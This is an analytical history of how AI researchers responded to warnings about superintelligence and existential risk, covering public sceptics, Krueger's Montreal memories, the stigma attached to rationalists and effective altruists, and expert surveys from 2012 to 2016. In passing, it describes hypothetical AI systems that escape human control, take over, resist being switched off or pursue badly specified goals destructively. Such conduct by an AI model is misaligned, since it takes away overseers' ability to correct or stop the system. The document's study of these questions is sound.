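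Ng concluded that there was nothing useful to do yet. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, agreed. Decades earlier he had written a brief paper on the philosophical questions that AI would raise, and decided that the problem was too remote to think about productively. Shane Legg of DeepMind disagreed at NIPS. He said people could already study, for example, how to keep a system's goals stable as it changes, how to make it accept interruption and how to confine it, and could turn the thought experiments in Bostrom's book into formal problems. He thought AI safety was both overblown and underemphasised, because the press made the danger sound imminent while the research had too few people and too little money.

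Legg's examples rebut the claim that nobody could think of anything to do, but they don't settle whether the results would carry over to a real AGI. Ng agreed that someone should try, so his remaining disagreement with Legg was over how many people it was worth assigning to the work.

### What the other sceptics said

Etzioni disputed the argument for danger as well as the timing. In the passage that Naam quoted, he said that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy" by assuming that a smart computer will create its own goals and have a will of its own. Russell's argument did not assume this, because in his version people supply the goal. A stronger form of Etzioni's objection is that people might build very intelligent systems that only answer questions and never act. Bostrom had considered this and was unsure it would be safer, because the system might contain something that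 behaved like an agent. He gave the far-fetched example of a machine that is asked whether a DeLorean car could travel back to 1955 and has the police impound one to test the idea.

Naam's commercial reason for confidence was that nobody would buy a self-driving car with its own opinions about where to go. He is probably right about that, but people do want self-driving cars to act without supervision, and Russell's problem requires only unsupervised action and a badly specified goal.

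When Khatchadourian interviewed him, Etzioni was milder. He had called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", but he agreed that the field would one day have to face profound philosophical questions. He thought no responsible person would predict anything like AI within five or ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason why it shouldn't happen within a million years. He did not rule out being wrong about the pace, but he wanted evidence. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, made no such allowance. He told Khatchadourian that it was "ridiculous to talk about such things so early" because AI was "eons away".

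LeCun was the most vocal sceptic and described the singularity as so far off that "we can write science fiction about it". At NIPS he compared progress towards general AI to a journey through mountains in fog, where travellers can see some peaks but not how many more are hidden. That is a reason to doubt any predicted date for general AI, including a distant one. In a longer answer, which *AI Researchers On AI Risk* reprints, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far away, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". He mentioned the bioethics panels set up before genetic engineering was widely used. He also agreed with Bengio that there was quite a bit of time.

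The press treated Horvitz as a straightforward sceptic. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* quoted him on the prospect of losing control of intelligent machines: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." But he made that comment in the same month that he signed the FLI letter. He had earlier told American public radio that expecting one of his laboratory's virtual receptionists to lead to a machine that took over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. In the same interview he said the stakes were high enough to justify some effort even if the chance was small, so "No Threat" is a poor summary of his opinion.

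Geoffrey Hinton was the least typical of the sceptics. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London, Khatchadourian heard him tell Bostrom that he didn't expect AI before 2070. His date alone would place him with the people who thought there was no hurry, but he also said he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He explained that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but in truth the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

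Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that otherwise there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence". Another scientist called out that they should all get drinks, and the conversation ended. Hinton had conceded most of what Russell wanted researchers to concede, years before he became famous for saying so. Almost the only reassurance he offered was the distant date he had given.

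Khatchadourian thought it was difficult to take a middle position in public in 2015, partly because Bostrom's book had helped to polarise the argument. He wrote that more researchers were beginning to suspect that profound questions lay ahead, but that most were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Ng told Fusion that lost jobs were the bigger worry.

### Scott Alexander's list

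In May 2015 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a popular blog, was frustrated by articles that quoted only Ng and LeCun, so he published his own list of researchers in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He limited it to prestigious researchers in AI or machine learning who had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He found ten living researchers who qualified, and added Turing and Good.

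Several of the ten were eminent. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning, saw a significant chance that people in his audience would live to see human-level AI. He said such machines would "not be under our control" and that anyone who made superintelligent slaves would have superintelligent adversaries. Shanahan was about to publish a book that treated the singularity as both a threat and an opportunity. But under Alexander's rule, the list also included people who were not worried. Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed this because he saw the machines as humanity's heirs.

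Naam had asked what "actual AI researchers" thought of the risks and quoted only sceptics. Alexander's list is enough to show that some researchers disagreed with the sceptics, but not what share of the field did. He had searched for believers, with help from people at MIRI and FLI, and found ten, while nearly 4,000 people attended NIPS that year. A sceptic could easily have made a longer list on the other side. The ten also had not all formed their opinions separately. Legg and Marcus Hutter had both worked at a small Swiss institute that Jürgen Schmidhuber, also on the list, helped to direct, and Shanahan and Andrew Davison were both professors at Imperial College.

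A commenter made the related objection that people who are optimistic about life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists, and suggested it would likewise be no surprise if some AI researchers believed in superintelligence. Alexander replied that nobody could fairly dismiss the researchers as biased and also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, because that would leave no one to trust. Another reader answered that the researchers might be biased and the outsiders ignorant. That seems right, so neither list could settle the matter without a look at the arguments.

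Alexander thought the two sides largely agreed, and he didn't want a contest between lists. As he read them, sceptics said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that calls to ban AI research were foolish, and the leaders of the AI risk movement accepted both points. Bostrom and MIRI's outgoing director, Luke Muehlhauser, expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did in a survey Bostrom had helped run. Alexander concluded that the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing. The sceptics would accept a few bright people starting work on the problem as long as nobody panicked, and the believers asked for much the same.

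This describes Horvitz well, and also LeCun in his longer answer. Ng came close to it at NIPS seven months later. It doesn't describe Feigenbaum, who thought even the discussion was ridiculous. It also leaves out the dispute over whether a very capable machine would be dangerous at all, which Etzioni had raised in the article Alexander was answering. Alexander acknowledged one serious difference. Some people feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from human level to far beyond it too fast for anyone to react, and they wanted the work finished before that could happen. He suspected that most researchers with opinions on the subject had not understood this possibility.

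FLI liked his conclusion. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, summarized it as agreement among researchers that "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Almost anyone could accept that without having an opinion on whether AI might cause human extinction.

Two remarks on Alexander's page are about what it was like to hold these views inside the field. Davison, who worked on robot vision, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006. He introduced this as "going out on a limb in the proper scientific circles", to which he hoped he belonged. Russell said that senior people, whom he didn't name, were telling him that the field needed to take the issue very seriously, though they had never shown any concern in public.

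## The cost of association with rationalists and effective altruists

In late 2012, David Krueger was thinking about graduate school when he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks and concluded that human-level AI might be a couple of decades away instead of a century. This alarmed him, and the next year he began a master's degree at the University of Montreal, then one of a handful of centres for deep learning. He later became a professor at Cambridge and, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute. In 2026 he published his memories of the Montreal group.

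Krueger had expected the experts to have good reasons not to worry, to look forward to AI replacing humanity, or not to have thought about it. A few did look forward to it, but most had not thought about it. The subject first came up over drinks, when someone from the lab asked the table what would happen once AI was superhuman. Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", and that after that it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a system would probably want to spread through the universe and would have better uses for the Earth's matter, but this did not help.

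Then Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out and, as Krueger remembers it, annoyed virtually every AI researcher. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, said that people read too much science fiction. Bengio went on Canadian radio to play down the danger and posted the interview to the lab's mailing list, along with an article criticising the FLI open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. They continued the argument in person, and Krueger best remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks size is all that matters, but it doesn't address Stuart Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives.

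Krueger hoped that Russell's support would change things, but Krueger's colleagues dismissed Russell as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach based on hand-written rules. By about 2016, politeness had mostly replaced the open mockery. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and describe their own work. He felt they were treating him like a cult member, changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs. Bengio had meanwhile come to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should work on it, but that other problems were more pressing.

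Krueger is recalling events from more than ten years ago, and he now thinks that human extinction is more likely than not and believes that events have proved him right. But he also reprinted his first email to the list from the time. In it he assured his colleagues that FLI's research priorities were not just the result of Elon Musk distorting them with $10 million, and he guessed that FLI had deliberately toned down the urgency to win wider support. He referred the lab to Alexander Kruel's interviews on LessWrong to show that other researchers had opinions on the subject.

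As a student, Krueger wrote 21 replies to a list that included his supervisor, so he was not silenced, and his career survived. He seems to have suffered mainly ridicule. People who shared his fears but learned to keep quiet, or who left the field, would be much less likely to write a memoir, so we can't judge from his how many of them there were.

### Other memories

Bengio gave his own explanation in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He recalls that human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and that the systems in his lab were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He also assumed that human-level AI would work so differently from existing methods that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety and was content to continue his own research. In retrospect,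 he thinks he was "looking the other way" because it is painful for researchers to consider that their work might be destructive.

Bengio's account does not mention rationalists or any fear of what colleagues would think. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he had been interested in AI risk for about a decade, which fits with his having answered a student eleven times. If his memory is right, he sincerely thought the danger was remote, and his pride in the work made that easier to believe. But he ran one of the world's best deep learning labs and had much less to lose from an unpopular opinion than a doctoral student did.

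In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI before joining Russell's centre at Berkeley, described how researchers he met at NeurIPS reacted to the idea of existential risk from AI. Some asked how anyone could worry about extinction when robots couldn't yet fold laundry. Others said progress was now so fast that anything might happen. A third group thought AI would obviously replace humanity and that nothing could be done about it, or even that replacing humanity was the field's job. Very few wanted to work on the problem. He guessed that at least 30% now accepted that the danger might be real, including those resigned to it, and that six years earlier the figure would have rounded to zero. This was a rough impression, and he pointed out that he heard only from people polite enough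 to talk to him.

Critch has also written that he and about a hundred people he knows had all tried to discuss the risk with mainstream intellectuals and institutions, who ignored them or scoffed. He met these people largely through effective altruist and rationalist events, so his count shows that the experience was common among people who tried to warn others, but doesn't measure how much of the field was hostile.

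### Why the messengers were easy to dismiss

In 2014, a researcher who looked into the people behind the warnings would soon have come across futurism. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to build a safe superintelligence rather than to warn people about one. It took its present name only in 2012. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the subject back through Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who gave 2045 as the date of the singularity. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at the edge of the "visionary fringe", if not beyond it, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden takes the danger seriously but calls this scepticism "perfectly reasonable", because the early arguments lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. Rees evidently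 still thought the danger deserved study, since he went on to co-found CSER.

Yudkowsky was self-taught, and he and his colleagues put much of their work online without submitting it to a journal or conference. He proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. Burden explains that Yudkowsky meant this as a design philosophy, not a blueprint, and left open how much agreement among people it would need. Someone who trained image classifiers would have found nothing in it to program or test.

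Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but Krueger recalls that AI researchers often dismissed his book as "philosophy". Machine learning advances largely through shared tests that compare new methods with old ones, and the book had no results of this kind. Some of its thought experiments also sound absurd in summary. In one, someone tries to make the paper clip machine safe by asking for exactly one million paper clips. The machine can never be certain that it has made a million, because it might have miscounted or its hardware might have failed. Each recount makes success slightly more probable, so a system that maximises the probability of success has a reason to turn the whole planet into equipment for counting paper clips. The serious point is that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, but this is easily lost when a newspaper reduces the example to a robot that keeps counting.

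The press found stranger material on LessWrong. In 2010 a user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea. The ban made the idea famous, and *Slate* ran a story about it in July 2014. Russell's argument is unrelated, but a reader who knew the community mainly from such stories had little reason to look further.

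Famous supporters made this problem worse. Yudkowsky later argued that Musk's remark about summoning a demon had started public discussion of AGI when Stephen Hawking's careful article could not, because Hawking sounded like someone trying hard to appear sober. If he was right, the campaign got its publicity from the remark that researchers found easiest to ridicule.

Politics also hurt the rationalists' reputation later in the decade. The British journalist Tom Chivers published a book about them in 2019, and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised his explanation in *Book Review*. According to Chivers, misogynists and white nationalists gathered on rationalist forums because people there would debate them politely, while other sites would have banned them. The rationalists came to be associated with these groups, even though leading rationalists condemned Donald Trump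 and many wanted open borders.

### Judging an argument by its source

These facts could keep researchers from taking up the subject in two ways. A researcher who knew little about the argument might infer from its source that it was probably bad, and so be sincerely unconcerned. One who already found it convincing might hide his concern so that colleagues would not associate him with the people who made it.

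Dismissing a claim because of its source is often reasonable. Nobody has time to read every manifesto about the end of the world, and most of those that come from outside a technical field, without peer review and with a date attached, are wrong. AI researchers had also seen fifty years of failed forecasts about their own subject. Peer review is a crude filter that misses good work, but it does better than chance. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS had two separate committees judge the same tenth of the conference's submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%, against roughly 77% if both had chosen at random.

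The reply is that judging an argument by its source is only a substitute for examining it. Once someone has read the argument and can see whether its steps follow, the author's education and friends add little. People who use the source to decide whether to read the argument may never get that far. It seemed to Krueger that his colleagues hadn't thought about the subject, and if so, they could hardly have rejected it on its merits. Aaronson praised Chivers for being nearly the only outsider to judge whether the rationalists' ideas were true or false, rather than how quirky or offensive they were.

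Russell, who had the credentials, the publications and the textbook, publicly supported the argument in 2014. Anyone who had ignored it only because it came from amateurs now had a reason to read it. Some prominent researchers did respond, and signed the open letter he drafted. If Krueger's memory of Montreal is right, others discounted Russell because he didn't build neural networks. This was partly fair, since it made him a weaker guide to how fast they would improve. But it was a poor reason to skip his argument, which was about machines that maximise an objective, because researchers train neural networks to do well on an objective too.

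Aaronson's case shows how personal these judgements could be. He had known Yudkowsky since about 2006 but had never counted himself a rationalist. The movement's "cultier aspects" repelled him, and he once toyed with renaming his blog "More Wrong". He also objected to the cause itself, because he thought paper clip machines were a distraction from climate change. By 2019 he had moved much closer to the movement, and he gave four reasons. Progress in deep learning had made human-level AI within his lifetime seem a real possibility, and people working on AI risk had begun to publish papers with problems he could imagine working on. The other two reasons were social. He admired Scott Alexander's writing, and he learned who his friends were when feminist bloggers attacked a comment he had written about his own youth.

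He said he had learned nothing new about dangerous AI from the quarrel over his comment. One of his readers objected that he had joined an intellectual movement partly because people outside it had treated him badly. In fact he had changed his mind more about the people in the movement than about the danger, and he still didn't know whether a misaligned AI would threaten civilisation within 500 years. But if friendship can draw someone to a question regardless of its merits, dislike can presumably keep him away from it too.

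It is harder to find good evidence that people who privately worried about AI risk kept quiet for fear of being associated with rationalists and effective altruists. Andrew Davison's remark about going out on a limb and Russell's about his silent senior colleagues come closest, but neither man said the rationalists were the reason.

Critch attributed the silence instead to computer scientists' habit of rarely discussing any harm their work might do. In 2018 a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in computing, complained that researchers described only the benefits of their inventions. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that grant applications had rewarded this habit for fifty years, because applicants who mentioned that their research might make society worse would lose the money. NeurIPS did not require statements about negative effects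 until 2020. On this account, researchers would have left extinction out of their grant applications whatever they thought of LessWrong, since they also left out harms such as racial bias.

### Keeping a distance

People who wanted to work on the problem inside machine learning needed a way to describe it. Critch said that from about 2015, those who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism. He wasn't sure this had been a mistake, since it was hard to talk about any bad outcome at the time, but it caused confusion. He had often heard people say that self-driving car navigation wasn't really AI safety, which baffles anyone who doesn't know what the speaker means by the term.

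He suggested testing how well the disguise worked by reading any page of MIRI's research agenda as if it were about recommending films or building a good personal assistant. The page still makes sense. A reader who finds existential risk ridiculous can likewise read the influential 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without having to think about that risk. Critch considered this a strength, because such papers could fit into existing research.

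*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) has a similarly sober abstract. It calls safety a priority for machine learning "as with other powerful technologies", and lists problems such as making systems withstand hazards and detecting hazards when they arise. Dan Hendrycks was worried about extinction, and was soon writing about it openly. In his experience, the word "safety" had been gaining respect because people connected it with reliability, while they still derided talk of superintelligence as unserious. But the abstract's wording was not necessarily meant to hide his worry, since the problems were real for the systems of 2021 and a co-author could care about them for that reason alone.

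Careful wording made it easier for researchers to take up the work, but it also hid how many of them feared human extinction. This could create pluralistic ignorance, because a student who read a dozen such papers might conclude that nobody respectable was thinking about extinction, even if half the writers were.

In 2020 Critch and Krueger took the opposite approach. Their research agenda, about a hundred pages long, discussed extinction throughout and used the term "existential safety" to avoid ambiguity. They didn't argue that the risk was high, because they wanted the agenda to be useful both to readers who put it at 1% and to those who put it at 30%. Critch admitted that the agenda would "not go down easy" with people unwilling to think about extinction.

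The source of funding could be as awkward as the vocabulary. Sam Bowman, who studied language models at New York University and worked on AI safety, thought that one research contest with a large prize, subjective criteria and judges from the small core of the safety community would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, even though he expected the judging to be fair. He was also helping to run a $250,000 prize, which he acknowledged raised some of the same concerns, although it had a more precise scoring system and a larger, more varied panel.

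Bowman also wrote that one of the biggest obstacles to discussing safety in universities was that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the basic arguments. Some of the advocates' arrogance may have been a response to earlier contempt. Critch estimated that at least thirty people he knew had decided that mainstream institutions knew nothing and could not be trusted. People who feel that way will spend more time among friends and less time persuading strangers, which will make them look even more like members of a sect.

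Stigma explains only part of the isolation of AI safety advocates, because some preferred to stay out of sight. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the field developed around the idea that a small group of very clever people could solve the problem without anyone's help or permission. These advocates also feared that public attention might set off a race to build superintelligence.

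### FTX and the argument over surveys

Until November 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was a major funder of effective altruist projects concerned with the distant future. That summer, Bowman warned newcomers to AI safety that this money looked odd to outsiders. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, then collapsed, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His crimes had no bearing on whether an AI might resist being switched off, but they gave anyone who disliked effective altruism a much better reason to distrust its judgement, and gave researchers a new reason to avoid its name.

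The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more intellectual attack in 2024. They grouped rationalism, effective altruism, transhumanism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and traced the pursuit of AGI through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They criticized people who were building AI as well as people who feared it, arguing that the same beliefs motivated both. A disreputable ancestry can explain why people hold an idea without showing that the idea is false. Gebru and Torres also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined purpose to test it against. This engineering argument is closer to Russell's position than their tone suggests.

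The dispute also reached the surveys that both sides used to find out what researchers thought. AI Impacts, which had run the 2016 survey, published a much larger one in early 2024, with 2,778 respondents. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers suspected this had influenced the questions.

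Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that if the complaint was that her group were effective altruists, it was "probably hard to head off", though she supposed she could denounce the movement. As for bias, she said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments *against* expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people thought. She claimed only that there should be at least one survey on extinction, not that it was the only thing worth asking about.

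Neither her reply nor the funding settles whether the survey had an unconscious slant. A funder with strong opinions is a good reason to read the questionnaire closely, as Thomas Dietterich did. Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had signed the FLI letter in 2015, declined to take part because many questions seemed to him to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist. Requiring this is legitimate as long as anyone who reports the answers also states the assumption. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, had taken part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. His objection is stronger, since two people who both answer 5% may be thinking of quite different events.

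Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis. He was probably right, but many of the researchers who told journalists in 2015 that there was nothing to fear probably hadn't done one either.

Roughly one in seven of the 20,000 or so researchers AI Impacts invited answered the survey. If researchers who distrust effective altruists tend to ignore such invitations, the answers will come disproportionately from people who don't mind the association, and the survey will overstate the field's concern. Nobody knows how large this effect is. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, but she had ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who want her to do more work.

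## What researchers said when asked anonymously, 2012 to 2016

Journalists in 2014 and 2015 could quote only researchers who were willing to talk and who knew their colleagues would read the article. A survey that leaves names out of its results can reach researchers who are less willing to speak publicly. Between 2012 and 2016, AI researchers answered three such surveys relevant to superintelligence. Two asked how good or bad the outcome might be. The other, which Oren Etzioni commissioned, asked only when superintelligence would arrive, but his article about it was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

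Researchers were divided over the risk from intelligent machines long before LessWrong existed. Donald Michie's 1972 survey asked 67 computer scientists when such machines would arrive and how great the risk was that they would ultimately take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

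### Four groups of experts

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. They had seen some people treat superintelligence as a serious risk and others treat it as science fiction, and they wanted to know how common each opinion was. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) because "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups. They defined HLMI as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was.

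The survey invitations went to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI or one of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited living authors in AI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Assuming that it would exist at some point, they then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

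| Group | Invited | Replied | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 18% |

The conference-goers supplied 115 of the 170 replies, so the overall figures mostly reflect their opinions. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and the attendees knew who was asking. Those at the AGI meetings were also committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing general intelligence. Nearly half of them named whole brain emulation, copying a brain in software, as one of the most promising routes to HLMI, while none of the most cited authors did.

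The most cited authors are the better guide to mainstream opinion, and they were less worried. On average they put the chance of a good outcome at 60% and a bad one at 21%, including the 8% for existential catastrophe. The paper's abstract reports that "experts" put the chance of a bad outcome at about one in three, which is true only of the whole sample. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, was more careful in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in December 2014. He used only the most cited group and correctly called the 8% an average, although the whole sample's higher figure would have suited his case better.

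An average of 8% still does not fit the newspapers' portrayal of experts as certain there was nothing to fear. But only 29 people answered, so a few high answers could have raised the average considerably. If three people had answered 60%, they would account for about six of the eight points, and everyone else could have answered close to zero.

The dates give some support to those who said there was no hurry. The most cited authors gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within a little under four decades. They gave only a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass people within two years after HLMI, and 50% within thirty years. The published dates are a little too early, because Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date.

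Seventy-one of the hundred most cited authors did not reply, and they may have thought differently from those who did. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI's promises in the 1960s, refused to take part: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought all talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To check whether other non-respondents agreed, the organisers chose 28 of them at random and pressed them by email, and three replied. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than was typical for that group, not later as Dreyfus's letter would lead one to expect, but two people are far too few to settle the matter. The comparison also covered only dates, so it doesn't show whether non-respondents were less afraid.

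### Etzioni's question

Etzioni suspected that Müller and Bostrom had polled the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. Eighty (41%) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose "never".

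It is surprising that as many as a quarter answered "never", given how few prominent researchers said in public that superhuman AI was impossible. But the answer is ambiguous, because a respondent could think superintelligence possible in principle and still expect that people will never build it.

In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that most of the fellows did not see superintelligence as a threat. Stuart Russell, one of the fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", wrote a reply with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at Bostrom's institute. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* mainly objects that Etzioni claimed to know whether experts thought AI was a threat but had not asked them.

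Respondents who gave the same answer about when AI would arrive could still disagree about its danger. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, names Geoffrey Hinton and Edward Feigenbaum among the people who answered the survey. Hinton doubted that people could control a more intelligent machine, while Feigenbaum thought it ridiculous even to discuss the danger. Both expected AI to be far off, so both could honestly have ticked "more than 25 years".

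Dafoe and Russell also argued that Etzioni's results agreed with Bostrom's. More than half of the most cited authors in the earlier survey had thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so most respondents to Etzioni's survey would be expected to pick the later date. Bostrom thought the earlier survey's respondents had given too little probability to late arrival, and his book's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, since these are also more than 25 years away.

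Walsh, a computer scientist in Sydney who had no part in the quarrel, was less sure that anyone could compare the two sets of dates. They looked similar if Etzioni's question meant "When will the chance of HLMI reach 90%?" But Etzioni didn't ask about probability, and "more than 25 years" could mean any date in 2042 or later.

Walsh sided with Etzioni about the sample. He suspected that AGI enthusiasts had skewed Müller and Bostrom's results toward earlier dates, and in early 2017 he put the same HLMI question to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics experts. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI authors and 2065 among the roboticists. He also asked 548 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median of 2040, so their forecast was much like the general public's.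 Etzioni had been right that mainstream researchers expected HLMI later, but their forecasts did not show whether they were worried about it.

Dafoe and Russell also overstated their case in places. They wrote that more than half of Bostrom's most cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. That figure combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe", so a respondent who expected mass unemployment but no extinction could be counted in the majority. It is good evidence that many leading researchers did not think advanced AI was sure to be benign, but weaker evidence for a headline about existential risk.

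The magazine printed a conciliatory reply from Etzioni below their article on 2 November. He said he should not have quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and that he had apologised to Bostrom, who accepted. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but insisted that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, such as the data from his survey. He did not answer the objection that his survey data did not address risk.

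### The authors at NIPS and ICML

In May and June 2016 a group led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers. It contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015 and received 352 replies, or 21%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the group offered payment, promised confidentiality and left the subject out of the invitation, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong opinions about superintelligence. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so most of the percentages are based on fewer than 352 people. Dafoe was on the team, and FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy supported the work.

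One question used Müller and Bostrom's five outcomes, with "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad one. The median probabilities were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. They add up to 80% instead of 100% because each median was calculated separately, and the respondent who gave the median answer for one outcome may not have given it for another.

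The 5% is a median, meaning that half of those who answered gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5% or more. The 8% from the most cited authors in the earlier survey, with which it is often compared, was a mean. If nine researchers answer 2% and a tenth answers 60%, their median is 2% and their mean is 7.8%. The two surveys may therefore have found similar opinions or quite different ones. Scott Alexander compared the two sets of figures on his blog Slate Star Codex and thought they looked much the same. He also gave the figure for neutral outcomes as 40%, when it was 20%.

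Respondents to both surveys had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and judge its long-run effects. Someone who expected HLMI in 2150 could therefore put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% and still agree with Andrew Ng that worrying about it now was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Another set of questions quoted Russell's argument from Edge and asked whether the problem it described was important. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem, 19% that it was not important, 31% that it was moderately important, 34% that it was very important, and 5% that it was among the most important problems in the field. That 70% considered it at least moderately important is strong evidence that machine learning researchers as a body did not find the argument silly, at least when they read it in Russell's sober wording.

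The next question was how valuable it was to work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI. Of the respondents, 63% said less valuable or much less valuable, 28% said about as valuable, and just over 8% said more valuable. Three quarters rated the problem at least as hard as others in the field.

Respondents were more supportive of "AI safety research". Forty-seven per cent wanted society to give it a higher priority and 11% a lower one. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text has 48% and 12%.) But the questionnaire defined the term broadly, giving as examples work to make algorithms easier for people to interpret, mathematical verification of AI systems, policy research on how to spread the benefits of AI, and research on long-term existential risk. A researcher who dismissed Bostrom's warnings could still support more safety research because they wanted more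 reliable medical software.

AI Impacts summarised the results as "broad support" for both the premises and the conclusions of AI safety arguments. That is fair for the premise that badly chosen objectives are a real problem, but too strong for the conclusion that people should work on it now, because nearly two thirds of respondents preferred other work.

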